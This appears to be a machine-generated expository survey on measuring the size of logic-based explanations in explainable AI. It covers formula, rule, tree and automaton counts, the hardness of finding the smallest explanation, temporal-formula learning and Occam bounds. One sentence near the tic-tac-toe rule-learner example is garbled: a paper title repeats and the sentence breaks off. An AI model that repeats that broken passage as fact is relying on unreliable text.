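# Formula size as a measure of explanation simplicity

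## What counts as the size of an explanation

Explainable artificial intelligence tries to give people usable accounts of why a computer system behaves as it does. The system may be a classifier, which sorts inputs into classes (grant the loan, refuse the loan), or an agent, which acts step by step over time. Logic-based methods explain the system with a logical formula, a collection of if-then rules, a decision tree or an automaton that reproduces its behaviour exactly or nearly. Many different objects can describe the same behaviour, and most methods choose the smallest, on the assumption that it is the easiest to understand. Whether people do find it easiest is a question about human readers, but the technical question of how to measure size comes first.

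### Formulas, rules, trees and automata

A logical formula combines variables, each of which is either true or false. Suppose a lender checks three facts about an applicant: p, her income is above some threshold; q, she has held the same job for two years; r, she has never missed a payment. The lender grants the loan when at least two of the three hold. The connectives "and", "or" and "not" join variables into larger expressions, and a literal is a variable or its negation, such as p or "not p". With these the lender's policy reads:

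(p and q) or (p and r) or (q and r)

This formula is in disjunctive normal form (DNF), an "or" of "and"s of literals. Each "and" group is called a conjunction, or term. Conjunctive normal form (CNF) is the reverse, an "and" of "or"s, and its groups are called clauses. The same policy in CNF is (p or q) and (p or r) and (q or r), which means that no two of the facts may both be false.

Each conjunction of a DNF can also be written as a rule, such as "if p and q, grant". In a rule set, which some papers call a decision set, the reader can interpret each rule on its own. In a rule list, or decision list, the rules are ordered and joined by "else", and the first rule that applies determines the outcome. As a list, the lender's policy could be "if p and q, grant; else if not p and not q, refuse; else if r, grant; else refuse". The third rule is wrong outside its place in the list, because an applicant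 with r but neither p nor q is refused.

A decision tree tests one variable at a time and branches on the result until it reaches a leaf, which holds the decision. For the lender, it can test p, then q, and then r only if p and q differ. An automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads a sequence symbol by symbol and accepts or rejects it. To process the lender's three answers in turn, it needs three states, for zero, one, and two or more "yes" answers so far. Automata are mostly used to describe agents, as is temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

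All of these are global explanations, because they cover the lender's behaviour on every possible applicant. A local explanation covers the output on one input. For an applicant with p and r true and q false, "p and r" is enough, because those two values fix the decision whatever q is. Such a set of values is called a sufficient reason, and if no value can be removed from it, it is also called an abductive or prime implicant explanation. An applicant with p, q and r all true has three of these minimal explanations, each two values long. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) uses "global" differently. Its "global abductive explanation" is any pattern of values that guarantees a class, which corresponds to one conjunction of the DNF and not to the whole formula.

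Faithfulness, or fidelity, is how closely an explanation agrees with the model it explains. "Grant the loan if p" is one symbol long and agrees with the lender on six of the eight combinations of p, q and r, so an explanation can be very short if it is allowed to be wrong a quarter of the time. Readers cannot be relied on to notice such errors. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on measuring explanations without human subjects, points out that a person who meets a strange explanation cannot tell whether the explaining method failed or the model really does decide that way.

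### Ways of counting

The most literal measure counts the symbols in a formula. In *Explainability via Short Formulas*, Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues (2022) define size as the number of occurrences of variables, two-place connectives and negations, not counting brackets, so "not not (p and p)" has size 5. The lender's DNF has size 11: six variable occurrences, three "and"s and two "or"s. Factoring out p gives the equivalent formula (p and (q or r)) or (q and r), which has size 9.

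Allowing more kinds of operator shortens the formula further. Rosenberg, Brubaker and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI using expressive Boolean formulas*, include counting operators, so the policy becomes AtLeast2(p, q, r). They draw a formula as a tree with operators above and literals at the tips, and define its complexity as the number of nodes (here 4) and its depth as the longest path from top to tip. Negation does not add to a formula's complexity, and one "or" may join any number of parts.

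For other objects the customary counts are different again. Dembinsky and colleagues list depth, nodes and leaves for trees, the number of rules and of conditions per rule for rule-based explanations, and nodes and edges for graphs. An automaton drawn as a graph has its states for nodes. Applied to the lender, the counts come out like this (depth follows Rosenberg and colleagues):

| Explanation of "at least two of p, q, r" | What gets counted | Result |
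|---|---|---|
| DNF formula | symbols; literals; nesting depth | 11; 6; 2 |
| Factored formula | symbols; literals; nesting depth | 9; 5; 3 |
| Formula with counting operator | symbols; literals; nesting depth | 4; 3; 1 |
| Rule set with a default rule | rules; conditions in total | 4; 6 |
| Rule list | rules; conditions in total | 4; 5 |
| Decision tree | tests; leaves; depth | 5; 6; 3 |
| Automaton | states | 3 |

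The factored formula has fewer symbols and literals than the DNF, but the DNF is shallower. It is not obvious which of the two a reader would prefer. The DNF is repetitive, but a reader who notices that it lists every pair can stop reading. The factored formula is shorter, but it treats p differently from q and r, although the policy treats all three alike. The counting formula is the smallest by every measure, at least for a reader who knows the operator. Finding out which of the three is easiest would require testing them on readers.

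Authors define "size" differently. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (Wesonga, 2026) defines the size of a DNF as its number of terms, and its width as the number of literals in the longest term. *Toward Better Depth Lower Bounds* (Chukhin, Kulikov and Mihajlin, 2024) counts the leaves of the formula's tree, which are its literals. The lender's DNF has size 3 by Wesonga's definition, 6 by that of Chukhin and colleagues, 10 by that of Rosenberg and colleagues, and 11 by that of Jaakkola and colleagues.

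The choice of count matters because different counts can rank the same formulas differently. "Not p and not q and not r" has 8 symbols and three literals, while "p and q and r and s" has 7 symbols and four literals. Measures for rules also differ. Ordyniak and colleagues measure a rule set by its conditions plus one for the default, and a rule list by its conditions plus one for every rule, which makes the lender's set (7) smaller than the list (9). *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2020) adds one for every rule in a set too, and its sets have no default, so the refusals need three rules of their own. This raises the set's size to 18, twice that of the same list, which is still 9.

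The number of rules is a popular count and probably the weakest. Yu and colleagues object that three rules with 100 conditions each are most likely harder to comprehend than five rules with 20 each, and they minimise the total number of literals instead. The opposite failure is just as easy to find. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (2025)

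One comparison of rule learners uses tic-tac-toe endgames, where the true answer is eight rules of three conditions, one for each winning line. Two of the models classify perfectly. One has 8.0 rules averaging 3.00 conditions, and the other has 313.6 rules averaging 2.02. The second would count as simpler if size were measured only by conditions per rule.

A deeper disagreement lies between the size of the whole model and the size of what one person needs to hear about one case. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT*, measured both on benchmark datasets. To explain a case from a rule set, one quotes a rule that applies. To explain it from a list, one must also go through the earlier rules and show why they did not apply. Among models that fit the training data perfectly, the smallest lists averaged 9.1 literals and the smallest sets 23.3, yet an explanation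 of a single case took 7.0 literals from the lists and only 3.3 from the sets. When the models could trade some accuracy for brevity, lists came out ahead on both counts, with 2.4 literals against 6.9 for the model and 2.1 against 3.4 for the case. (Those last averages cover whichever datasets each tool managed to solve, so the gaps are rough.)

Trees show the same split. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) uses the number of leaves as a global measure, because it equals the number of rules that can be extracted from the tree. It uses depth as the most conditions that must be checked for one case. The path for one case can include conditions that the explanation doesn't need. In the lender's tree, the applicant with p and r true and q false goes through all three tests, though p and r settle her case. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence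 for Decision Trees* (2025) cites a proof that this redundancy can be arbitrarily large. *Interpretable DNFs* (2025) drops the global count and deems a model interpretable if every decision has an explanation of at most k conditions, for some small k, so a tree of depth k qualifies however many leaves it has.

### Size depends on the permitted language

Suppose a lamp is wired to eight switches, any of which toggles it, so that the lamp is on when an odd number of switches are up. People understand this rule immediately, but the smallest DNF formula for it has 128 terms of eight literals each.

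Each conjunction must mention all eight variables, because one that left a variable out would stay true when that variable flipped, and every flip turns odd into even. Each conjunction is therefore true for exactly one setting of the switches. Half of the 256 settings are odd, so the formula needs 128 conjunctions, or 1,024 literals. Wesonga proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that n variables require at least 2^(n−1) conjunctions of n literals each. CNF is no shorter, since it needs a separate clause to exclude each of the 128 even settings.

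Nesting "and", "or" and "not" freely greatly reduces the number of literals. For two variables, "exactly one of x and y" is (x and not y) or (not x and y), with four literals. The four-variable formula replaces x with one two-variable formula and y with another. Each of them appears twice, so the count rises from 4 to 16, and going to eight variables raises it to 64. The University of Waterloo lecture notes *Boolean Formulas* give this construction, which uses n² literals when n is a power of two. Khrapchenko's method, a classical technique that Chukhin and colleagues build on, shows that n² is also the minimum. With a connective for exclusive-or ("one or the other but not both"), the eight-variable formula needs only eight variable occurrences and seven connectives.

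Size varies even more when other formats are included. A decision tree for the lamp has 256 leaves, because every branch must test all eight switches. An automaton has two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", and would still have two for a thousand switches.

So "the smallest explanation" always means the smallest in some language, and the choice of language settles much of the outcome before any algorithm starts minimising. Jaakkola and colleagues deliberately leave this open. In their general definition, a logic comes with a complexity measure, which can be any function that assigns numbers to formulas. With this freedom, one could add an operator for each behaviour to be explained, and every explanation would have size one, but nobody could read the operators. A new operator helps only if the reader can treat what it stands for as a cognitive chunk, a combination of conditions that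 a person handles as one unit, whether or not it has a name.

There is a fair case for allowing counting operators in explanations, since people do use checklists. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a diagnosis that requires some minimum number of symptoms. For "at least three of five", their formula has a complexity of 6, while a decision tree needs 19 tests and the CNF they generated has 29 literals. That CNF uses auxiliary variables, though, and a plain one over the five original variables has ten clauses of three literals each. The comparison shows that the operator saves symbols, but the claim that it also saves the reader effort is inferred from what Rosenberg and colleagues call an intuitive idea, that adding literals or operators generally makes a formula less interpretable.

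### What "interpretable" may mean

The idea closest to size is simulatability, which Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes as a person's ability to take the input and the model and step through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. He distinguishes a version that depends on the model's total size from one that depends on the work for one prediction. For trees, total size can grow much faster than the work per prediction. The lamp's tree has 255 tests, but any one setting of the switches uses only eight. Lipton also argues that no type of model is inherently interpretable, since a deep enough tree or an unwieldy rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses his notion, and ensures that ordinary decision trees meet it by capping their depth. The cap limits the work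 per case, but it applies to the model and doesn't involve a reader.

Simulatability does not measure whether a person believes the model or finds it satisfying. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) distinguishes three properties that people tend to group under the word "interpretable". One model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases. Many experimenters also time their readers, so that comprehensibility covers both speed and correctness. A model is more justifiable if it violates fewer constraints from the user's prior knowledge, and more plausible if a user is more likely to accept it as an explanation.

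Their examples show how the three differ. A model in which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones is comprehensible but does not agree with what people know about weather. The forecast that tomorrow will be about as warm as today is comprehensible and agrees with experience, but few people would accept it as an explanation of the weather. The third example compares two rules that a program learned for predicting the quality of life in cities. Users rated "host city of the Olympic Summer Games" highly as a reason for a high quality of life, but gave low ratings to a rule that required at least one music record made in the city and at least 22 companies or organisations. Anyone can apply either rule, and neither contradicts common knowledge.

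Length plays no part in the weather examples, and the third example confounds it with subject matter, since the unpopular rule has two conditions and the popular one has only one. The same problem arises in practice. Cheng, Kadıoğlu and Wang (2026), in *BoolXLLM*, use the number of literals as one of their proxies for interpretability, but they built their system partly because short rules can still confuse non-technical readers. Their example is a rule with three conditions for predicting whether a bank's customer will subscribe to a product: a call longer than 393 seconds, a figure for "nr.employed" of at most 5,076, or the month of March. Most readers have no idea what "nr.employed" is, and counting the rule's literals does not measure that difficulty.

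Comprehensibility and plausibility also need different experiments. To test comprehensibility, an experimenter can ask readers to predict the model's output on new cases and score their answers against what the model actually outputs. Plausibility has no correct answer to score against, and Fürnkranz and colleagues hold that experimenters can measure it only by asking people which explanation they find more convincing.

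## How methods search for the smallest explanation

Once a researcher has fixed a language and a way of measuring size, explaining a classifier becomes the optimisation problem of finding the smallest correct description of its behaviour. Most of the methods below minimise size outright, so they choose among correct descriptions by size alone, whereas many programs that learn rules from data only add a penalty for size to their other goals.

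### The smallest formula for a model and for a case

Jaakkola and colleagues split the task into two problems. The global problem is to find the smallest formula equivalent to a given one, meaning that both have the same truth value on every input. For the lender's two-of-three policy, one smallest formula using "and", "or" and "not" is (p and (q or r)) or (q and r), which has size 9. Factoring out q or r instead of p gives two other formulas of the same size, so the policy has three smallest explanations.

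The local problem starts from a formula, one input, and the truth value that the formula has on that input. The explanation is the smallest formula that meets two conditions:

1. It has the same truth value on that input.
2. On every input where the explanation has that truth value, the original formula has it too.

An applicant with p and q true and r false gets the loan. "p" meets the first condition but not the second, because the lender refuses an applicant who has only p. "p or q" fails for the same reason, and "not r" fails because it is true of an applicant with none of the three facts, whom the lender also refuses. "p and q" is the explanation because it meets both conditions and no other formula of size 3 or less does, apart from "q and p".

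An explanation of a refusal must instead be false for the person refused, and the policy must be false whenever the explanation is. Suppose an applicant has p but neither q nor r. The smallest formula that meets both conditions is "q or r", so she was refused because she has neither two years in her job nor a clean payment record.

The definition allows a local explanation to be any formula, not just a list of the applicant's own attributes. Jaakkola and colleagues prove, however, that in propositional logic a smallest local explanation can always consist of part of the input. Any smallest explanation of a "true" output can be rewritten as an "or" of conjunctions, each of which mentions every variable in the explanation. Exactly one of these conjunctions agrees with the input. That conjunction is a sufficient explanation by itself, and it uses each variable only once, so it is no longer than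 the original formula. Negations do not change this, because all negated variables can share a single "not", as in "p and not (q or r)".

Outside propositional logic, this need not hold. One of their examples is to explain why the polynomial x⁵ − 2x⁴ − x³ − 5x² − 2x − 3 is positive at x = 4. The smallest explanation is x − 3, which is not part of the input "4". It is positive at 4, and wherever it is positive the polynomial is too, because the polynomial is x − 3 multiplied by factors that are always positive.

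### Why exact minimisation is hard

The local problem for propositional logic is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard classes of problems. "Complete" means that the problem belongs to this level and is as hard as anything in it. The first level includes NP, the class of problems where a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, even if finding one may take very long. At the second level, checking is hard as well. To confirm that a handful of values settles the output, a computer must establish that no setting of the remaining variables would change it, and 40 variables have about a trillion settings. As far as anyone knows, even a machine that answered every NP question in one step would still face a long search.

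The proof turns a known puzzle of this kind into the problem of finding a short explanation. The puzzle is to choose values for some variables x₁ to xₙ so that a formula holds whatever values the other variables take. For each x, the proof adds a partner that stands for "x is false". It then builds a new formula that is true when every pair has at least one true member and either the puzzle's formula holds or some pair has both members true. The input to explain sets every variable to true. An explanation must include at least one member of each pair, since otherwise both could be false. An explanation limited to n variables must therefore include exactly one from each pair, which amounts to choosing a value for each x. The explanation is sufficient exactly when that choice solves the puzzle, so a fast method for finding short explanations would also solve such puzzles quickly.

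The problem drops to NP-complete if the formula is in CNF and only the output "true" needs explaining, because a computer can quickly check whether a CNF is true everywhere. The same holds for explaining "false" when the formula is a DNF. This helps in practice because, as Jaakkola and colleagues point out, automated insurance decisions usually need explaining only when they are rejections. In the 2025 journal version, Jaakkola and colleagues show that the problem is already at its full hardness for DNF formulas, and they extend the complexity results to ensembles of decision trees. Buchfuhrer and Umans, cited in the 2022 paper, proved that the global problem is complete for the same level when size counts only variable occurrences, though under a somewhat looser notion of completeness.

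These are worst-case results, and programs can still solve moderate instances. Jaakkola and colleagues used answer set programming, in which the programmer states the conditions on a solution and a solver searches for sets of facts that meet them. Their program picks a subset of the input's literals, checks that the subset still determines whether the formula is true, and minimises its size. One benchmark was the n-queens problem of placing n queens on an n-by-n chessboard so that none attacks another. They took correct boards with 8 to 24 queens and moved one queen to a wrong row. The program explained the failure by a pair of queens that attack each other or by a single misplaced queen, roughly as a person would. For a correct board, the smallest explanation reproduced the solution. Someone who doubted the board would rather be told that no two queens share a row, column or diagonal, but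 that is a general rule and not part of the input, and using it cannot make an explanation smaller under the local definition.

The other benchmark was the dominating set problem, in which one chooses a set of points in a network so that every point outside the set has a neighbour inside it. The program explained why a set worked by returning a smallest dominating set, in networks of 100 to 550 points. It explained why a set failed by returning a point and all its neighbours, none of which were in the set. Explanations of failure were harder to compute, and their tests stopped at 50 points. Running times tended to grow exponentially in both benchmarks. Jaakkola and colleagues caution that short expressions can be difficult to parse, and they suggest studying normal forms whose structure makes the meaning plain.

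### Reasons that cannot shrink and reasons that are shortest

A smallest local explanation is a sufficient reason with the fewest possible literals. Many programs instead find a sufficient reason from which no literal can be dropped, which is a weaker requirement. For example, when p, q and r are all true, the formula p or (q and r) has two such reasons, "p" and "q and r", and the second is twice as long as the first. If "q and r" were replaced by a conjunction of fifty true variables, a program could return a reason with fifty literals even though "p" alone is sufficient.

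The literature calls an irreducible reason "minimal" and a shortest reason "minimum". The usual way to find an irreducible reason is to start with all the input's values and try to drop them one at a time. The order can change the result. In the example, a program that tries to drop p first ends with "q and r", while one that tries q first ends with "p".

Programs look for irreducible reasons instead of the smallest ones because irreducible reasons are much faster to find. With a decision tree, a program can quickly test whether a set of values is sufficient by following every branch compatible with those values and checking whether all the leaves give the same output. It can then reach an irreducible reason by trying to drop each value in turn, which takes only one test per value. But *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020)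 proved that finding the fewest sufficient values is NP-complete even for a single tree.

Barceló and colleagues use such results to define when one class of models is more interpretable than another. Under their definition, a class is more interpretable, with respect to some question about its outputs, if answering that question is computationally easier. This gives a way to test the common claim that trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks, which people often make without a testable definition. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) applies the definition to ensembles, which combine the votes of several models. In the table, "fast" means that the time grows only polynomially, coNP is the counterpart of NP in which a computer can quickly check a reason for answering "no", and #P is a class of hard counting problems.

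| Task | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network | Ensemble of trees or of linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether given values are sufficient | fast | fast | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Find the fewest sufficient values | NP-complete | fast | complete for second level | complete for second level |
| Find the fewest changes that flip the output | fast | fast | NP-complete | NP-complete |
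| Count the accepted inputs that share given values | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Networks are harder than trees in every row, which matches the folk ranking. Whether trees or linear models are easier depends on the task. Finding the fewest sufficient values is easier for a linear model. The model adds up weights, so a computer can rank the features by how strongly each one supports the output and keep the top few. Counting is easier for a tree. Barceló and colleagues also showed that, under a standard kind of complexity assumption and a restriction on the weights, finding the fewest changes is harder for networks of 36 layers than for networks of 6.

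According to Bassan and colleagues, ensembles remain computationally hard to explain even when each model in them has constant size, and an ensemble of just two linear models is already hard. By contrast, several kinds of explanation are fast to compute for ensembles of a few trees. The shortest sufficient reason is not one of them unless P equals NP, because it is hard to find even for a single tree.

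Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have found the right notion of interpretability, and they note that their ranking depends on the choice of questions and on worst cases. A more basic problem is that their definition measures the work of producing an explanation, not the work of understanding it. For example, if a linear model takes a majority vote over 1,001 features and all of them are true, a computer can immediately find a shortest sufficient reason, but that reason has 501 literals.

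Researchers in this area start from the assumption that short reasons are preferable. Barceló and colleagues argue that a reason with fewer values gives more information about the decision. Bassan and colleagues say that smaller sufficient reasons are typically assumed to be more useful, and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) describes smaller sets of output-changing features in similar terms. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) finds that most complexity work on semifactuals ("even if this had been different, the output would be the same") also builds on minimum sufficient reasons. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reports a common complaint that reasons which must hold without exception can be excessively large, which is one motive for accepting reasons that hold only with high probability.

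### Temporal formulas and automata

Explaining an agent means explaining its behaviour over time, which can be recorded as traces. Each trace records which basic facts hold at each step of one run. In *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, Neider and Gavran (2018) take two sets of traces, such as runs in which a system failed and runs in which it worked, and look for the smallest temporal formula that is true of every trace in the first set and false of every trace in the second.

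If size did not matter, it would be easy to separate the two sets of traces. For each pair of traces, one from each set, a program could describe the first step at which they differ, then join all these descriptions with "and" and "or". The resulting formula separates the examples perfectly but only catalogues their differences. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (2024) likewise turns to minimal size after noting that this trivial solution exists. Minimising size stops the program from memorising the examples and is also supposed to make the result readable. On readability, Neider and Gavran state their belief that people understand small formulas more easily than large ones, and they say that this belief justifies the effort of the search.

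The program tries each formula size in turn, starting from 1. For each size, it writes a large propositional formula that has a solution exactly when some temporal formula of that size separates the traces. The variables encode which operator or fact stands at each position in the temporal formula, how the positions connect, and whether each part is true at each step of each trace. The program then runs a SAT solver, which searches for values that make the propositional formula true. The solver either finds a solution, which can be translated back into a temporal formula, or proves that none exists. The first temporal formula found this way is the smallest possible, because the solver has already ruled out every smaller size.

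"Size" here means the number of distinct subformulas, so a part that occurs twice counts once. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (2021) uses the same measure. The lender's DNF would have size 8 instead of 11, and the factored formula 7 instead of 9. This count fits the solver, which can store a repeated part once, but a reader still has to read it twice.

Neider and Gavran tested the method on 192 artificial sets of traces. It often timed out when the traces in a set totaled more than about 2,000 steps. A second method solves small subsets exactly and combines the resulting formulas in a decision tree. It scaled much better, but its formulas were on average 1.41 times larger than the exact ones. About 70% were the same size, and a few were four times as big. Neider and Gavran defend the larger formulas by arguing that people find decision trees easy to understand, which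 is another assumption about readers.

Neider and Gavran's most instructive test concerned ZooKeeper, a system for coordinating computers, in which the machines ("nodes") elect a leader by exchanging messages. In one schedule of messages, three nodes ended up committed to different leaders. Given 20 orderings of events from this schedule and 20 from a successful election, the program returned a formula meaning "node 1 receives no message from node 2 until node 1 commits to a leader". This suggests that the election failed because node 1 committed too early. Neider and Gavran had left out of the basic facts which leader each node chose. They explain that including it would have risked an answer that stated the obvious, that two nodes had committed to different leaders. Searching for the smallest formula does not by itself rule out such answers, because an obvious formula can be as short as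 a useful one.

Automata can serve as explanations of recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence symbol by symbol and update an internal state. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) use L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* builds an automaton by querying whether given sequences are accepted and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the proposal is incorrect, L* receives a counterexample. Running the network answers the first kind of query. For the second, Weiss and colleagues group the network's internal states into a rough automaton and compare it with the proposal. When the two automata classify a sequence differently, they run the network on that sequence. If the network's output differs from the proposal's, the sequence is a counterexample for L*. Otherwise, the grouping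 was too coarse, and they refine it.

For networks trained on random ten-state automata, most extracted automata had 10 or 11 states (one had 155), and they agreed with the networks at least 99.8% of the time on average. An older method, which cuts each dimension of the network's internal state into intervals, often produced automata with over 60,000 states. Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, scored perfectly on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. The extraction soon showed that this network also wrongly accepted "25.net", but it produced no good automaton within the time limit. One proposed automaton had 134 states and classified the training data nearly at random. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned.

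Every automaton that L* proposes is minimal, meaning that no smaller one accepts the same sequences. This requirement is easy to meet, because there are fast methods for minimising a given deterministic automaton, in which each symbol leads from a state to exactly one next state. They remove the states that no input reaches and merge any two states that give the same outcome for every possible continuation. Suppose a six-state automaton for the lender counts "yes" answers from zero up to "five or more" and accepts from two onwards. All the states from two upwards can merge, because they lead to the same outcome whatever answers follow. Zero and one must stay separate, because one more "yes" leads to a loan from one but not from zero. The resulting three-state automaton is the only minimal one, apart from the names of its states.

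Formulas lack this advantage of automata. No known method finds smallest formulas quickly in general, and a smallest formula may not be unique. The lender example has three, even in a three-variable case. Automata also lose their advantage when the search starts from examples instead of a finished automaton. *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples* (2021) cites a result that the size of the smallest automaton consistent with a set of examples is hard to approximate even to within a polynomial factor.

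### Contrasts and wider coverage

*Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) extends the minimal-formula approach to questions of the form "why P and not Q?". An answer consists of a formula for the first case, a formula for the second, and a shared context that holds in both. The program minimises the total number of variable occurrences and, among equally short answers, chooses the one with the largest context. Suppose p and q are true and r is false in one case, only p is true in another, and the question is why exactly two variables are true in the first and exactly one in the second. A smallest answer has "q" for the first case, "not q" for the second, and "p and not r" as the context.

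When there is only one actual case, the program must also construct the alternative, and minimising length can then produce one that differs from the actual case more than necessary. In an example from Geibinger and colleagues, a classifier calls a bird a pelican if it has a pouch under its beak. It calls a bird a seagull if it has no pouch, is small, and has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. The actual bird is large, with a pouch, a white body, webbed feet and no grey wing. The shortest answer to why it is not a seagull is that it has a pouch, whereas a small bird with no pouch and a grey wing would be a seagull. This answer uses four variable occurrences but changes three things about the bird. Keeping the wing as it is would change only two things, but the answer would then have to mention the white body and webbed feet, for a total of five occurrences. They therefore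 define a separate problem of finding the smallest change, which is the one to solve when a user wants to know how close the bird came to being a seagull.

Most of these problems are again complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The program, also written in answer set programming, was tested on small decision trees for three standard datasets. For a depth-three tree that classifies glass, the full contrast between two classes contained 16 variable occurrences and had no shared context, while the contrast for a single piece of glass contained five.

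*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that accepts longer explanations in order to cover more cases. An ordinary sufficient reason fixes some features at their exact values, so it covers few other cases when features are continuous. The new method instead derives inequalities that can relate features to each other, such as age and cholesterol. For a network that predicts heart-attack risk from 13 features, ordinary reasons had 8.1 conditions on average, and most features stayed fixed. The new explanations let all or nearly all of the features vary but had 51 conditions. Exhaustive pruning cut these to between 3.8 and 6.4, depending on the method, but took roughly 8 to 17 seconds per case instead of 0.04 and did not finish within the time limit on two larger networks. The pruned explanations are simpler than the ordinary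 ones by number of conditions. But one condition may now be an inequality over several features, and it is far from clear that a patient would rather read four of those than eight plain values.

### Fitting the reader's vocabulary

A short formula is useless to a reader who does not know its terms, as with the bank rule that uses "nr.employed". In *From Explanations to Intelligible Explanations*, Coste-Marquis and Marquis describe a man with blurred vision whose doctor suspects Marfan syndrome. This explanation is a single symbol, the shortest possible formula, but the man has never heard of the disease.

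The proposed remedy is to model the reader as a set of familiar terms and to tell him everything that follows from the explanation and can be expressed in those terms. If a patient understands "blurred vision", "myopia" and "hereditary disease", he learns that he has blurred vision and a hereditary disease but does not have myopia. This increases the explanation's size from 1 to 6. He also cannot work out which disease he has, and the new statement no longer explains his blurred vision because it includes it. If he already knows that myopia is not hereditary, the doctor can leave out "not myopia" because he can infer it.

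Some unfamiliar terms have exact translations, so replacing them loses nothing from the explanation. The doctor prefers Marfan syndrome to myopia partly because the man shows the "thumb sign". The man doesn't know that term either, but it is equivalent to "the thumb is hypermobile and longer than usual". This translation uses three symbols instead of one, but he can understand it.

Translating an explanation into familiar terms can make it much longer, though. To remove an unfamiliar variable, one makes two copies of the formula, replaces the variable with "true" in one and "false" in the other, and joins them with "or". Each removal can double the length, and in the worst case no compact result exists, even when the original explanation was a plain conjunction. A translation may also be exponentially shorter than the original. Coste-Marquis and Marquis conclude that the requirements on an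 intelligible explanation are not independent, because putting a short formula into words the reader knows can make it too long to follow.

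## Theoretical arguments for preferring small explanations

People who look for short explanations often appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that one should not assume more than necessary. In *Explaining with Short Boolean Formulas in Practice*, a talk on their joint work with Jaakkola and others, Kuusisto and Janhunen (2023) give the razor as the reason for their interest in short explanations and cite a 1987 theorem in support. The theorem is sound, but it concerns learning from examples rather than reading explanations. Several other arguments are also called Occam's razor but rest on different premises.

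### A guarantee for learners

In *Occam's Razor*, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987) consider a learner that sees examples labelled by an unknown rule and must find a hypothesis that will be right about most future cases. They prove that the learner can do this efficiently whenever it has a fast method for finding a nearly smallest hypothesis that agrees with all the examples.

The core of the proof is a short counting argument, which Kearns and Vazirani (1994) give in a textbook chapter that is also called *Occam's Razor*. Suppose the learner chooses from a finite class H of hypotheses, and call a hypothesis bad if it is wrong about more than a fraction ε of all cases. A bad hypothesis gets one random example right with probability less than 1 − ε. It gets m independent examples right with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). H contains at most |H| bad hypotheses,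 so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). To keep this chance below some small δ, it is enough that

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With probability at least 1 − δ, any hypothesis in H that fits that many examples will be wrong about at most a fraction ε of new cases. This assumes that the examples are independent, new cases come from the same source, the labels contain no errors, and H contains a hypothesis that fits. H must also be fixed before the learner sees the data, since otherwise |H| does not count all the hypotheses the learner might have chosen.

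Formulas over 10 variables and 3 connectives use 13 symbols. If each connective comes before the parts it joins ("or p q" for "p or q"), brackets are unnecessary and a formula of size 9 is a string of 9 symbols. There are about 11.5 billion strings of up to 9 symbols. Most of them are not formulas, but counting too many hypotheses only makes the bound more conservative. With ε and δ both at 0.05, about 524 examples are enough for formulas of size up to 9, and about 4,679 for formulas of size up to 90. Each additional symbol adds about 51 examples to the number needed.

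The second figure shows that the bound can overestimate how many examples a learner needs. Ten variables have only 1,024 possible settings, less than a quarter of 4,679. If all settings are equally likely, about 3,070 random examples would include about 95% of them, and a learner could do as well by memorizing those examples.

The theorem also doesn't require the smallest hypothesis. Kearns and Vazirani define an "Occam algorithm" as one whose hypotheses grow more slowly than the number of examples, which is enough to rule out storing the examples in a table. One of their algorithms learns conjunctions and may return several times as many literals as the true rule contains, a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of examples. So the theorem gives a good reason to avoid very long hypotheses, but only a weak reason to do the extra computation needed to get from a short formula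 to the shortest one.

### The bound counts hypotheses, not symbols

The inequality does not include formula size. Size matters only because there are few short strings, and any other small class works just as well if the learner fixes it in advance. For example, a conjunction over ten variables can include each variable, include its negation, or omit it, so there are 3^10, or 59,049, conjunctions, and 280 examples are enough for this class. Some of these conjunctions have ten literals and at least 19 symbols, yet they have a better guarantee than a 9-symbol formula from the class of all short formulas.

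A class of unreadable formulas can need even fewer examples. If someone writes down 1,000 formulas of 90 symbols each before seeing any data, and one of them fits the examples, 199 examples are enough. Shalizi (2010) gives a more extreme case in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*. He numbers all possible rules and considers only those whose number is m^(m^m) for some prime m no larger than the number of examples. The third rule's number already has 2,185 digits, so most of the rules must be enormously complicated. But with 200 examples the list has only 46 rules, and the chance that any rule with an error rate above 5% fits every example is below 0.2%.

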